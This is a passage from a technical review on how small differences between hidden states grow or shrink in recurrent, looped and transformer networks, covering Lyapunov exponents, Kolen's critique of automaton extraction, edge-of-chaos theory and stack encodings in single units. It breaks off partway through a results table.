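# Sensitivity of hidden states to small changes in deep recurrent networks

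## Hidden states, repeated computation and ways of reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results. Each result is a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation vector. A recurrent network applies the same computation repeatedly, using each hidden state as the input to the next step. A small difference between two states can therefore grow over many steps and lead to different outputs, or shrink and lead to the same one.

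Small differences between hidden states matter to anyone who inspects a network's internals. Most tools that label a hidden state or describe it in words produce similar results for similar states. If the network's later steps lead from two similar states to different outcomes, such a tool can produce the same result for both and be wrong about one of them. The literature contains three competing views of small differences: repetition enlarges them, a network can store meaning in them, and a network has to suppress them to work at all.

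### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for inspecting language models, notes that one large Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then assigns each token a vector, which a stack of layers refines.

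*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard picture of this process. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and once from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

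### Three kinds of repetition

The classical recurrent network steps through a sequence. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, write its simplest form as

hₜ = φ(V hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), oₜ = W hₜ.

Here hₜ is the hidden state at step t, xₜ is the new input, oₜ is the output, V, U and W are weight matrices, b is a constant vector, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, applied to each number separately. Vogt and colleagues trained a more elaborate version on *War and Peace* in sequences of 100 characters, so the network applied the same weights 100 times per sequence.

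A looped model instead repeats computation in depth, sending its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it emits a single token. An ordinary transformer has separate weights for every layer. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout. Input layers, called the prelude, prepare the text. The shared block then turns a starting state h₀ into h₁, h₁ into h₂, and so on. Output layers, called the coda, convert the last state into token scores. Ouro repeats its whole stack, while Huginn repeats only a middle block and feeds the prelude's output into it on every pass. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) traces the idea back to Universal Transformers, which share weights across depth, and to deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for a state that the block leaves unchanged.

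The third kind of network takes its own continuous output as its next input. When a language model writes ordinary text, it computes a final hidden state and then picks one token from it. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out, that choice drops whatever else the vector represented, for instance several plausible next steps. A training method called Coconut leaves the choice out and passes the vector itself back in. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give the rule as

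hₜ = F(E(x), e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ),

where E(x) is the prompt in vector form, F is the transformer, and g is either a learned map or no change at all. Each hₜ is a "latent thought". After a set number of them the model goes back to producing words.

Under this rule, each latent thought depends on every earlier one, because attention covers all of them. In a looped transformer, attention also connects the token positions on every pass. Strictly speaking, the network's state is therefore the whole collection of vectors, and a change at one position can spread to later ones.

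A single pass through an ordinary transformer is also repeated computation, in a looser sense. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the state after each layer as the previous state plus an update, and treats the layer number as time. The update rule changes from layer to layer, and there are only 6 to about 100 steps, but the same mathematics of small differences applies.

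### Two senses of decoding

People use "decoding a hidden state" to mean two different things. The network itself decodes a state when its later steps turn that state into further states and finally into an output. An outside reader, meaning any tool that turns the state into a label, a word or a description, can also decode it. Aswal and colleagues make the same distinction between information that is observable in a state and information that causally affects what the model does.

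Three tools come up repeatedly in this field:

- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a hidden state. The probes in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) take a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, w·h + b, and squeeze it into a probability between 0 and 1.
- The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate state. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the result is the prediction the model would make if nothing more entered the residual stream.
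- Activation patching replaces a state in one run with the matching state from a run on another input, then measures the change in the output. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a state from the Eiffel Tower run makes the Colosseum run answer "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference.

Probes and the logit lens let an outside observer read a hidden state, while patching tests what the network does with it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token the lens ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

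An experiment by Aswal and colleagues shows how much the two senses can differ. They trained small Coconut models on a task that requires following links in a graph, then measured which nodes the model favoured after each latent thought. They found the pattern that earlier work had interpreted as breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. But a control model that did not feed hidden states back produced the same pattern. Removing the latent thoughts at test time lowered Coconut's accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%.

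Removing latent thoughts does not by itself show whether the model's answer depends on them, because the network may still reach the answer another way. So Aswal and colleagues also patched latent thoughts from a clean run into a run on a different prompt. On the graph task, this recovered none of the clean behaviour. The model's answers hardly depended on these states, even though a reader could find an orderly search in them.

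### How a small difference travels

For a fixed context, a transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) uses this to argue that a small change in an input vector should produce a nearby hidden state. This holds for a small enough change, but continuity does not limit how many times larger the change in the hidden state can be than the change in the input, and repeating the computation multiplies this factor.

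The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each number of the current state changes each number of the next. In the classical network, it is V with each row scaled by the slope of φ at the corresponding unit's input. In a residual layer, it is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the update, so a layer that adds nothing leaves any difference between two states unchanged.

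Call the first gap between two states δ₀. One step turns it into approximately J₁δ₀, the next step multiplies the result by J₂, and after n steps

δₙ ≈ Jₙ Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ δ₀.

The gain is the length of the gap after multiplication by the matrix divided by its length before. It depends on the gap's direction, because a matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. All small gaps of a given length form a sphere, which the matrix turns into an ellipsoid. The singular values are the stretch factors along the ellipsoid's axes, and the largest singular value is the largest possible gain.

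Largest gains from separate steps do not simply multiply. Suppose one step doubles the first number in a gap and halves the second, and the next step does the opposite. Each step has a largest gain of 2, yet together they leave every gap as it was. One has to multiply the matrices first and measure the stretch afterwards, which is how Farid defines the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

Λₙ = (1/n) × log of the largest singular value of Jₙ ⋯ J₁.

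The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the gain per step, for the direction that grows most over the whole run. A positive value means that some small differences grow over the run, and a negative value means that they all shrink. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit for an endless run, but a model with a fixed number of layers or loops has only a finite one. Researchers also use finite runs for sequence networks. Vogt and colleagues used 100 steps and averaged over ten input sequences. Their procedure also gives exponents for the directions that grow more slowly or shrink.

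Modest gains have large effects when they repeat. At a gain of 1.1 per step (an exponent of about 0.095), a gap between two hidden states grows to about 13,800 times its initial size after 100 steps. At a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.000027 of its initial size over the same number of steps. A gap of 0.001 that grows at 1.1 per step reaches 1 after about 73 steps, and starting with a gap ten times smaller delays this by only about 24 steps.

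The initial direction of a gap between two hidden states can further delay its growth. Suppose gaps grow along one fixed direction out of 4,096 and shrink along the others. A gap in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along the growing one. At a gain of 1.1 per step, it takes about 44 more steps to reach a given size than a gap of the same length that starts entirely along the growing direction.

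If two states differ by δ, a linear probe's weighted sum differs by exactly w·δ, however many steps the network still has to run. The probe therefore gives both states the same label unless its weights are large or the states fall on opposite sides of its boundary. The Jacobian lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes, does take the later layers into account, but it uses an average Jacobian estimated once on web text, so it can still be inaccurate for a state whose own Jacobian is far from that average.

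The product formula holds only while the gap is small. For example, the single-unit network hₜ = tanh(1.1 hₜ₋₁) has a gain of almost exactly 1.1 near zero. If two states start at −0.0005 and +0.0005, a gap of 0.001, the formula gives a gap of about 13.8 after 100 steps. This is impossible because tanh only produces values between −1 and 1. The two states instead settle near −0.5 and +0.5, about 1 apart.

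If the same network starts at +0.0005 and +0.0015, the initial gap is again 0.001 and the early gain is again 1.1, but both states move towards +0.5. Their gap widens to about 0.2 and then closes. The values near −0.5 and +0.5 are attractors, states towards which the repeated computation moves, and the starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. The other pair separates permanently because its two states start in different basins, which cannot be determined from the early gain.

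Whether a gap changes the outcome depends on its direction as well as its size. In the classical network the output is W hₜ, so a gap that W maps to zero has no effect on the output at that step, however large it is. It can still affect later outputs if V maps it to a direction that W does not map to zero. Aswal and colleagues found that latent thoughts often influence the answer through a few directions of the state. If a model always emits its highest-scoring token, a gap changes the text only when it makes a different token score highest.

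### What counts as near

Whether two states count as close depends on the distance measure and the scale of the states. The formulas above use Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between the two vectors. A distance of 0.001 is tiny if the states have length 10 and large if they have length 0.01. A large distance also doesn't always mean a different prediction. In the looped models that Liu and colleagues describe, the output stage normalises the vector before computing token scores, which removes its overall length. Doubling the vector just before normalisation therefore moves it a long way but leaves the prediction practically unchanged.

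The angle between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. Researchers usually report it as a cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The angle is misleading when all states share a large common part. Farid cites earlier work showing that a few activations in language models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and nearly independent of the input. If the same component of length 10 is added to two perpendicular vectors of length 1, in a direction perpendicular to both, the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 8, although the distance between them stays the same.

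GPT-2's hidden states crowd together in this way. Farid scaled each token's state to length 1 and averaged the states within each of 20 prompts. An AI assistant helped to write and run the code. The average would have a length near 0 if the states pointed in all directions, and 1 if they all pointed the same way. Its length stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 across the model's twelve blocks, which implies a typical cosine of very roughly 0.5 to 0.75 between the states of two tokens in the same prompt. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two GPT-2 states have anything particular in common.

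It is safer to compare a distance with the typical gap between real states. Farid does this when checking whether GPT-2's states return close to earlier ones during a text, setting the threshold for "close" so that 5% of all pairs fall under it. The result still depends on the reference set, because the typical gap may differ between pairs from one text and pairs from unrelated texts.

The scale matters for gain as well. With a gain of 1.1 per step, the length of a gap between two states grows about 13,800-fold in 100 steps, but if the states also become 10% longer at every step, the gap stays the same size relative to them.

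## The view that nearby states can have unrelated futures

A reader that gives similar labels to similar states relies on those states having similar futures. Around 1990, several groups of researchers made this assumption when they studied what small recurrent networks had learned from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. They suspected that the networks had learned to imitate finite state machines. A finite state machine has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. To recover the machine, the researchers recorded a network's hidden states, clustered nearby ones, and treated each cluster as one state of the machine.

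In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen objected that closeness is the wrong test of whether two hidden states count as the same state. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states by their current positions, so if a network enlarges small differences, a single cluster can contain states that produce different outputs for the same future inputs.

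### Kolen's demonstration

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units. He gives the weights directly and reports no training. The network takes no outside input, so each state determines the next. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise.

He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, and all of them gave the output A. After one iteration the points had moved to another corner of the state space and stretched along one dimension, and all of them gave B. At iteration 7 they straddled the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and others B. By iteration 10 the shape of the ball had disappeared, but all the points gave A again. At iteration 17 they had begun to spread along a two-dimensional sheet, giving both outputs, and by iteration 50 they had spread over the whole attractor.

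The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially and levelled off once the cloud filled the attractor. This exponential separation of nearby states is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the defining properties of chaos. An extraction program that put the ball into one cluster would find a state that sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B, even though the network is deterministic. A researcher who compared outputs only at iteration 10 would miss the problem, because all the points happened to give the same output there.

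Another of Kolen's examples, the logistic map x → 4x(1−x), shows the same effect in a system whose state is a single number, and it can be checked by hand. The output depends only on whether x is below or above 0.5. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 | below, below |
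| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 | above, above |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 | above, above |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 | above, above |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 | below, below |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 | below, below |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 | below, below |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 | above, above |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 | below, above |

The outputs agree for seven steps and first differ at step 8. The gap does not grow at every step, because the gain at x is the size of 4 − 8x, which is 1.6 at 0.300 but only about 0.3 at 0.5376. The gap therefore shrinks between steps 2 and 3. Over a long run the average logarithm of the gain is ln 2, so gaps typically double at each step. Two values a millionth apart would therefore give matching outputs for about ten more steps than these two. Ordinary 64-bit numbers hold 53 significant binary digits, so after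 roughly 50 steps rounding error alone becomes as large as the values themselves.

The values stay between 0 and 1 because the map folds the interval as it stretches it. For instance, 0.3 and 0.7 both go to 0.84. These values are far apart and give different outputs at the start, but their futures are identical from the next step on. Judging two states by the distance between them can therefore make their futures seem either more alike or more different than they are.

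### Why smaller clusters do not solve the problem

Kolen argues that using smaller clusters would not fix the extraction, because sensitivity to initial conditions eventually splits any cluster, however small. Of his examples, x → 2x mod 1 shows this most simply. It doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. If the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into thirds, A, B and C, a value in A moves to A or B, a value in B moves to C or A, and a value in C moves to B or C. If the interval is cut into 1,000 equal cells, each cell is 0.001 wide, and one step stretches it to 0.002, which covers two cells. Every cell has two possible successors however many equal cells are used, so the extracted machine is always nondeterministic.

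Information theory gives a more general reason. An observer who partitions the state space into cells and records which cell the state occupies at each step gets a sequence of symbols. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) defines the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy rate as the rate at which the entropy of these sequences grows, for the partition that makes it largest. The sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents estimates this rate. For the logistic map, the rate is ln 2 per step, or one bit, and a single cut at 0.5 is enough to reach it. In the long run, each new output is as unpredictable from the earlier ones as a fair coin toss. A finer partition tells the observer more about the present state, but the extra information stops helping with prediction after a limited number of steps because the network expands small differences.

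A finer partition helps for a limited number of steps. Knowing which of 1,024 intervals contains the starting value is enough to predict the first ten outputs of the logistic map, but predicting a hundred would take about 10³⁰ intervals. Kolen's argument therefore applies fully only to a network that runs indefinitely, although the precision needed for a fixed number of steps can still be impractical.

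### The choice of partition

Kolen's second argument, developed with Jordan Pollack, does not involve chaos. It uses the example of a dot on a wheel that turns at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes "l" if the dot is left of a dividing line and "r" if it is to the right. In the record, each run of r's is followed by a run of l's whose length differs by at most one. The records of many wheels turning at different speeds together form a language. Because slow wheels produce runs of any length, no finite state machine can check that the runs in this language match to within one, but a context-free grammar, which belongs to a more powerful class, can check this.

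If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the record has three runs whose lengths have to match. The pooled language then belongs to an even more complex class, the context-sensitive languages, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concludes that the researcher's choices help determine what kind of machine a system appears to be.

This argument is weaker than the first. The complexity comes from pooling wheels of all speeds. In the two-region case, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs. A network's own outputs also provide a partition that the observer did not choose. But an observer who invents categories for hidden states and decides how many to use has the freedom Kolen describes.

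Kolen objected to clustering as an explanation of how the network works, but not as a way for engineers to extract a finite state machine and then discard the network. Casey later replied that if a network has to imitate a finite state machine under noise, its nearby states cannot have unrelated futures.

### Chaos in large random networks

Three units with chosen weights show that a network can behave chaotically, but not how common this is. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers answered that question for large random networks in 1988. Kadmon (2024), in *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*, explains the puzzle behind their work: neurons that respond predictably in isolation become irregular inside a large network. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, give a full derivation of the result. In their model, the state hᵢ of each unit follows

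dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(g hⱼ).

The weights Jᵢⱼ are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/N, where N is the number of units. The parameter g sets how strongly each unit responds to a small input. Physicists call g the gain, but it differs from the gain of a step, which also depends on the weights and the current state.

Near zero, tanh(g h) is almost equal to g h, so the equation becomes linear. For large N, the largest real part of any eigenvalue of J is 1, so the fastest-growing pattern of activity changes at the rate g − 1. If g is below 1, all activity dies out and the Lyapunov exponent is g − 1, which is negative. If g is above 1, the zero state is unstable, but tanh keeps the activity bounded. The equations then have constant, repeating and chaotic solutions. Crisanti and Sompolinsky show that only the chaotic solution is stable, so chaos is the normal outcome in a large random network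 of this kind when g is above the critical value of 1.

Nearby states separate slowly just above the critical value, however, because the exponent there is only about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1 this is 0.005, so a gap between two states takes about 200 time units to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). At g = 0.9, a gap shrinks by the same factor in about 10 time units. The result also depends on the weights being asymmetric. If the two units in every pair influence each other equally, the network always settles into a constant state.

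Outside input can suppress the chaos. According to Kadmon, a constant input can raise the threshold for chaos, and oscillating input or even weak noise can reduce the fluctuations. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that under strong time-varying input, all trajectories converged on a single moving path, so the starting state no longer mattered. It also found that larger time steps sharply increased the entropy rate, so results for continuous time do not carry over exactly to networks that update in discrete steps. Both findings matter for looped models such as Huginn, which updates in discrete steps and receives the prelude's output on every pass. This repeated input makes Huginn more like a driven network than like Kolen's isolated one.

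Chaotic hidden states can still produce reliable outputs. Kadmon notes that the chaotic fluctuations in such networks take up at most about 10% of the available dimensions. If a signal is spread across many neurons, a readout that averages over them can recover it even while the individual neurons keep fluctuating. This reliability is statistical, because the chaotic directions do not separate cleanly from the others.

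### From time steps to layers

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied the same approach to depth. They studied ordinary feed-forward networks, in which every layer has its own random weights with variance σ_w²/N and random biases with variance σ_b². Suppose two states differ by a small gap. At each unit, the nonlinearity φ multiplies the gap by its local slope φ′, and the next layer's weights then mix the results. On average, this multiplies the squared length of the gap by

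χ₁ = σ_w² ∫ Dz [φ′(√q* z)]².

The integral is the average squared slope over units whose inputs follow a normal distribution with variance q*. The mean squared input per unit settles at q*, often within four layers. Because χ₁ describes squared length, each layer multiplies length by √χ₁, which is 1.1 when χ₁ is 1.21.

In a tanh network without biases, the boundary is at σ_w = 1. Below this value, the states shrink towards zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so χ₁ equals σ_w² and reaches 1 when σ_w does. This matches the critical value found in 1988, even though the network studied then reused the same weights at every moment. Biases push units towards the flat parts of tanh, so larger weights are needed to reach the boundary.

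When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike until their correlation is 1. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in its chaotic phase, and two different inputs approach a fixed correlation below 1, however similar they were at the start. This is the strongest form of the claim that nearby states have unrelated futures. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, which agreed closely with the theory, the correlation took about 20 layers to settle. Poole and colleagues call this "transient chaos" because a feed-forward network stops after a fixed number of layers.

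Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a limit on trainable depth. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a depth scale of −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9, about 99.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at the boundary. During training, gradients travel backwards through the same layers and change by the same factor, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They trained networks of different depths on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets and found that training succeeded only when depth was not much larger than the depth scale for correlations. Very deep networks of this type therefore have to start close to the boundary rather than in strong chaos.

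These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide layers. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), the boundary in a finite-width network lies at a larger weight variance than the formula gives, so a finite network exactly on the theoretical boundary is slightly on the ordered side.

Residual connections, which transformers also have, soften the transition considerably. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found that in random tanh networks with these connections, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value at a polynomial rather than exponential rate. Gradients still grow, but roughly as the exponential of the square root of depth. This happens because every layer adds to the residual stream, so its values grow, more tanh units saturate, and each layer enlarges differences less than the one before.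 As an illustration, if layer l multiplies a difference by 1 + 0.1/√l, the difference grows only about sixfold over 100 layers, compared with about 13,800-fold if every layer multiplies it by 1.1.

Gradients can still grow exponentially in networks with residual connections. Yang and Schoenholz found this in one design with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. They caution that they studied simplified networks without batch normalisation or convolutional layers. Each layer in their networks also had its own random weights, whereas a looped model applies the same block repeatedly and may stretch the same directions on every pass.

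### Are feed-forward networks safe?

Kolen thought that clustering works for feed-forward networks because each layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Such a map preserves neighbourhoods in the sense that it neither tears the space apart nor merges different points. But a layer can merge distinct states if it has fewer outputs than inputs or uses ReLU units.

Even when a network's map is a homeomorphism, it can send nearby states far apart. A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix is a homeomorphism onto its range, and so is a step of a recurrent network with an invertible matrix. Composing fifty such steps gives another homeomorphism, even if together they stretch a tiny ball across an entire attractor. With several units, a network can fold the stretched region back over itself without merging any points. The random networks of Poole and colleagues are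 a direct counterexample to Kolen's claim. When all layers have equal width, their weight matrices are almost certainly invertible, yet nearby inputs still separate in the chaotic phase.

Sensitivity to small changes depends on the gain at each step and the number of steps over which it compounds. A feed-forward network with a few layers is therefore usually less sensitive than a recurrent network that runs for a long time, but a deep feed-forward network may not be.

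A weaker version of Kolen's distinction holds. For any fixed number of continuous steps on a bounded set of states, the cells can be made small enough that states starting in the same cell end within a chosen distance of each other. If the number of steps has no limit, there may be no such cell size. A looped model with a fixed number of passes has one in principle, but the cells may have to be extremely small, and states near an output boundary can still produce different tokens.

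### Random weights and trained weights

The theory of random networks describes what happens before training. The formula for χ₁ assumes that the weights are independent, but training makes them depend on one another and on the data.

Some trained networks do have states that fit a finite machine. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata from recurrent networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small formal languages. Each language has a finite state machine that recognises it, so the networks had a finite solution to learn. Kolen's warning does not apply to every trained recurrent network, but success on these languages is weak evidence about tasks without a finite solution.

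Training appears to have two opposing effects on how quickly small changes grow in language models. Farid compared layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, over the course of training. Each layer came to stretch small changes more, which speeds up their growth over a whole pass through the model. But the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned, which slows that growth.

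## The view that networks can store meaning in small differences

Kolen's doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, can also read out stored data. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and removes the digit that crosses the point. Suppose the output at each step is the first digit after the point, and two starting values differ only in their twenty-first digit. Their first twenty outputs agree and the next one differs. This is ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions if the starting digits are arbitrary, but if an earlier computation set them to encode a message, the same steps read it out. The last part of the message becomes readable only because the map enlarges tiny differences between starting values.

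### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, built recurrent networks that store data in this way. Their networks use stacks. A stack is a memory that gives access only to its top item: a push adds a bit on top, and a pop removes the top bit. One unit of the network holds the whole stack as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. Each stored 0 becomes the digit 1, each stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. An empty stack is 0. For a bit b, the operations are:

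- push: q → q/4 + b/2 + 1/4
- top: 4q − 2, clipped to the range 0 to 1
- pop: q → 4q − 2·top − 1

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.859375. The top is 4 × 0.859375 − 2 = 1.4375, which clips to 1. A pop then gives 3.4375 − 2 − 1 = 0.4375, the value before the last push. For these numbers, a pop multiplies by 4 and drops the whole-number part, which makes it the base-4 version of Kolen's map.

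Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 makes the top bit easy to read. If the top bit is 0, q is between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In plain binary, the ten-bit stacks 0111111111 and 1000000000 would be less than 0.001 apart even though their top bits differ. A continuous function would need a slope of about 1,000 to separate them, and a steeper slope for longer stacks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which packs the state and the whole tape of a Turing machine into two numbers of this kind, gives the same reason for choosing 1 and 3.

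Bits further down the stack change q much less. Two ten-bit stacks that differ only in the bottom bit are 2/4¹⁰ apart, or about 0.000002. Each pop multiplies the gap by 4, so it is about 0.0001 after three pops, 0.008 after six and 0.5 after nine. The bottom bit is then on top, and the two stacks have values 0.25 and 0.75. As in Kolen's examples, the closeness of two states therefore predicts only their next few outputs.

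A Lyapunov exponent can fail to reveal a code like this. A run of only pops has an exponent of ln 4, or about 1.39 per step, which is twice that of the logistic map. But each push divides a gap by 4, so a run with equal numbers of pushes and pops gives this unit an average exponent of zero, even while it stores data in differences of a millionth.

Two stacks can simulate the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. One stack holds everything to the left of the machine's current position, and the other holds everything to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag's network takes about four updates for each step of the machine, and they estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program. The additional power comes from the units' intermediate values, since a network whose units could only be 0 or 1 would be a finite state machine.

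One consequence is that no algorithm can determine, for every network of this type, whether a given unit will ever reach zero, even given the exact weights and current state. The result assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited digits, which no real network has.

### The cost in precision

Each stored bit takes two binary digits. In binary, the base-4 digit 1 is 01 and the digit 3 is 11, so the first digit of each pair is the stored bit. The second is always 1 and only keeps the values apart. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep 24 significant binary digits, so they can hold about 12 stack bits. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps eight and can hold about four. A stack of 1,000 bits would need about 2,000 binary digits.

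Each pop from the stack magnifies any error in q along with the stored bits. If rounding changes q by 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003, twelve pops enlarge the error to 0.5, which is as large as the difference between a 0 and a 1 on top of the stack. Theorems on noise, beginning with Casey's, put stricter limits on such codes.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in working software. One version uses base 4 and 32-bit numbers, takes four layers per machine step, and is stable for typical inputs. Another needs only one layer per step but uses base 40, so each pop multiplies errors by 40. Bates calculates that this version can make nine reliable pops with 64-bit numbers, and reports that it degrades after about eight. This is enough to check a string of four matched pairs of brackets.

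The same library includes a transformer that simulates Turing machines without relying on small differences. It stores each past step as a separate vector of zeros and ones and uses attention to find the most recent symbol written at a position. Bates describes it as numerically exact in 32-bit arithmetic, although its memory grows with every step. A network that can read many earlier vectors therefore has less need to store information in the fine digits of one number.

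### Trees in fixed-width vectors

Siegelmann and Sontag chose their weights by hand, but Pollack (1988), in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, had earlier trained a network to develop its own code for nested data. His recursive auto-associative memory has a compressor, which turns two vectors into one of the same width, and a reconstructor, which turns that vector back into two. To store the phrase structure (D (A N)), where D is a determiner, A an adjective and N a noun, the compressor combines A with N, then combines D with the result. To read it back, the reconstructor splits the final vector in two, identifies D as a finished item, and splits the other vector into A and N.

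Pollack trained the two parts together, but only on single reconstructions, so repeated decoding works only if each reconstructed vector is close enough to the original for the next split to succeed. His first network encoded each tree as ten numbers. After training on a small set of phrases and sentences, it could also represent 32 new trees. Trees of the same grammatical type received similar codes, and one of the ten numbers appeared to separate sentences from other phrases. Nearby vectors in this network therefore often had related meanings, but the remaining detail still had to be enough to recover the subtrees.

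Other networks can use these codes without decoding them. A larger memory stored statements such as (LOVED JOHN MARY) in 16 numbers. Pollack trained a separate network to turn the code for "X loved Y" into the code for "Y loved X". He trained it on 12 of the 16 possible pairs of names, and it gave the correct result for the other four.

A network of fixed width must use small differences to store an unlimited number of trees. Pollack illustrated this with a function that interleaves the binary digits of two numbers, so that 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.100111. Subtrees at each successive level occupy finer digits, and the codes form a self-similar pattern. With one binary digit per leaf, a full tree with four levels of branching takes 16 digits and one with five takes 32, too many for a 24-bit significand. Pollack presented this as the limiting case of his memory, and his trained networks stored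 far too few trees to test it.

### What training finds

Even if a network can store meaning in small differences, training may never teach it to do so. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) reports that recurrent networks with only two hidden units learned to continue strings made of n a's, n b's and a c. The networks trained on values of n up to 1,000 and still worked for values between 2,000 and 2,200. If a single tanh unit held the whole count, its values for neighbouring counts would differ by less than 0.001 on average. But a network can spread a count over two units, and some gated networks have memory cells whose values have no upper limit, so success on this task doesn't prove that a network uses small differences.

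Nested brackets are a harder test. With one type of bracket, a network only needs to count how many are open, but with two types it must also remember their order, as a stack does. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) found that a gated network with a single hidden unit learned the one-type language perfectly, but all the recurrent networks tested failed on the two-type language. Training did not find a working stack code in this experiment, even though Siegelmann and Sontag had shown that suitable weights exist.

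The clearest evidence that training can produce a code based on size comes from Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ.

Here uₜ is a proposed new state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and zₜ contains gates between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old value the network replaces.

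Csordás and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units, to repeat sequences of one to nine random symbols from a set of 30. Each network received a sequence, followed by a signal to start repeating it. While repeating, it received its own previous output as its next input. The hidden state at the end of the sequence therefore had to hold all the symbols and their order. After training on a million sequences, the two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of unseen sequences without an error, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

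They then tested three explanations by changing the stored state and checking whether the output changed as predicted. The first explanation is that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state. The second is that each pair of neighbouring symbols has one. To test these two, they learned which directions belonged to which position or pair, then replaced that part of the state with the matching part from another sequence, which is a form of activation patching.

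Under the third explanation, a symbol's vector has the same direction at every position, and its magnitude indicates the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. To test it, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they added the difference between the new and old vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position, to the hidden state. The table shows how often each change produced the predicted sequence, averaged over five networks of each size.

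| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Size per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
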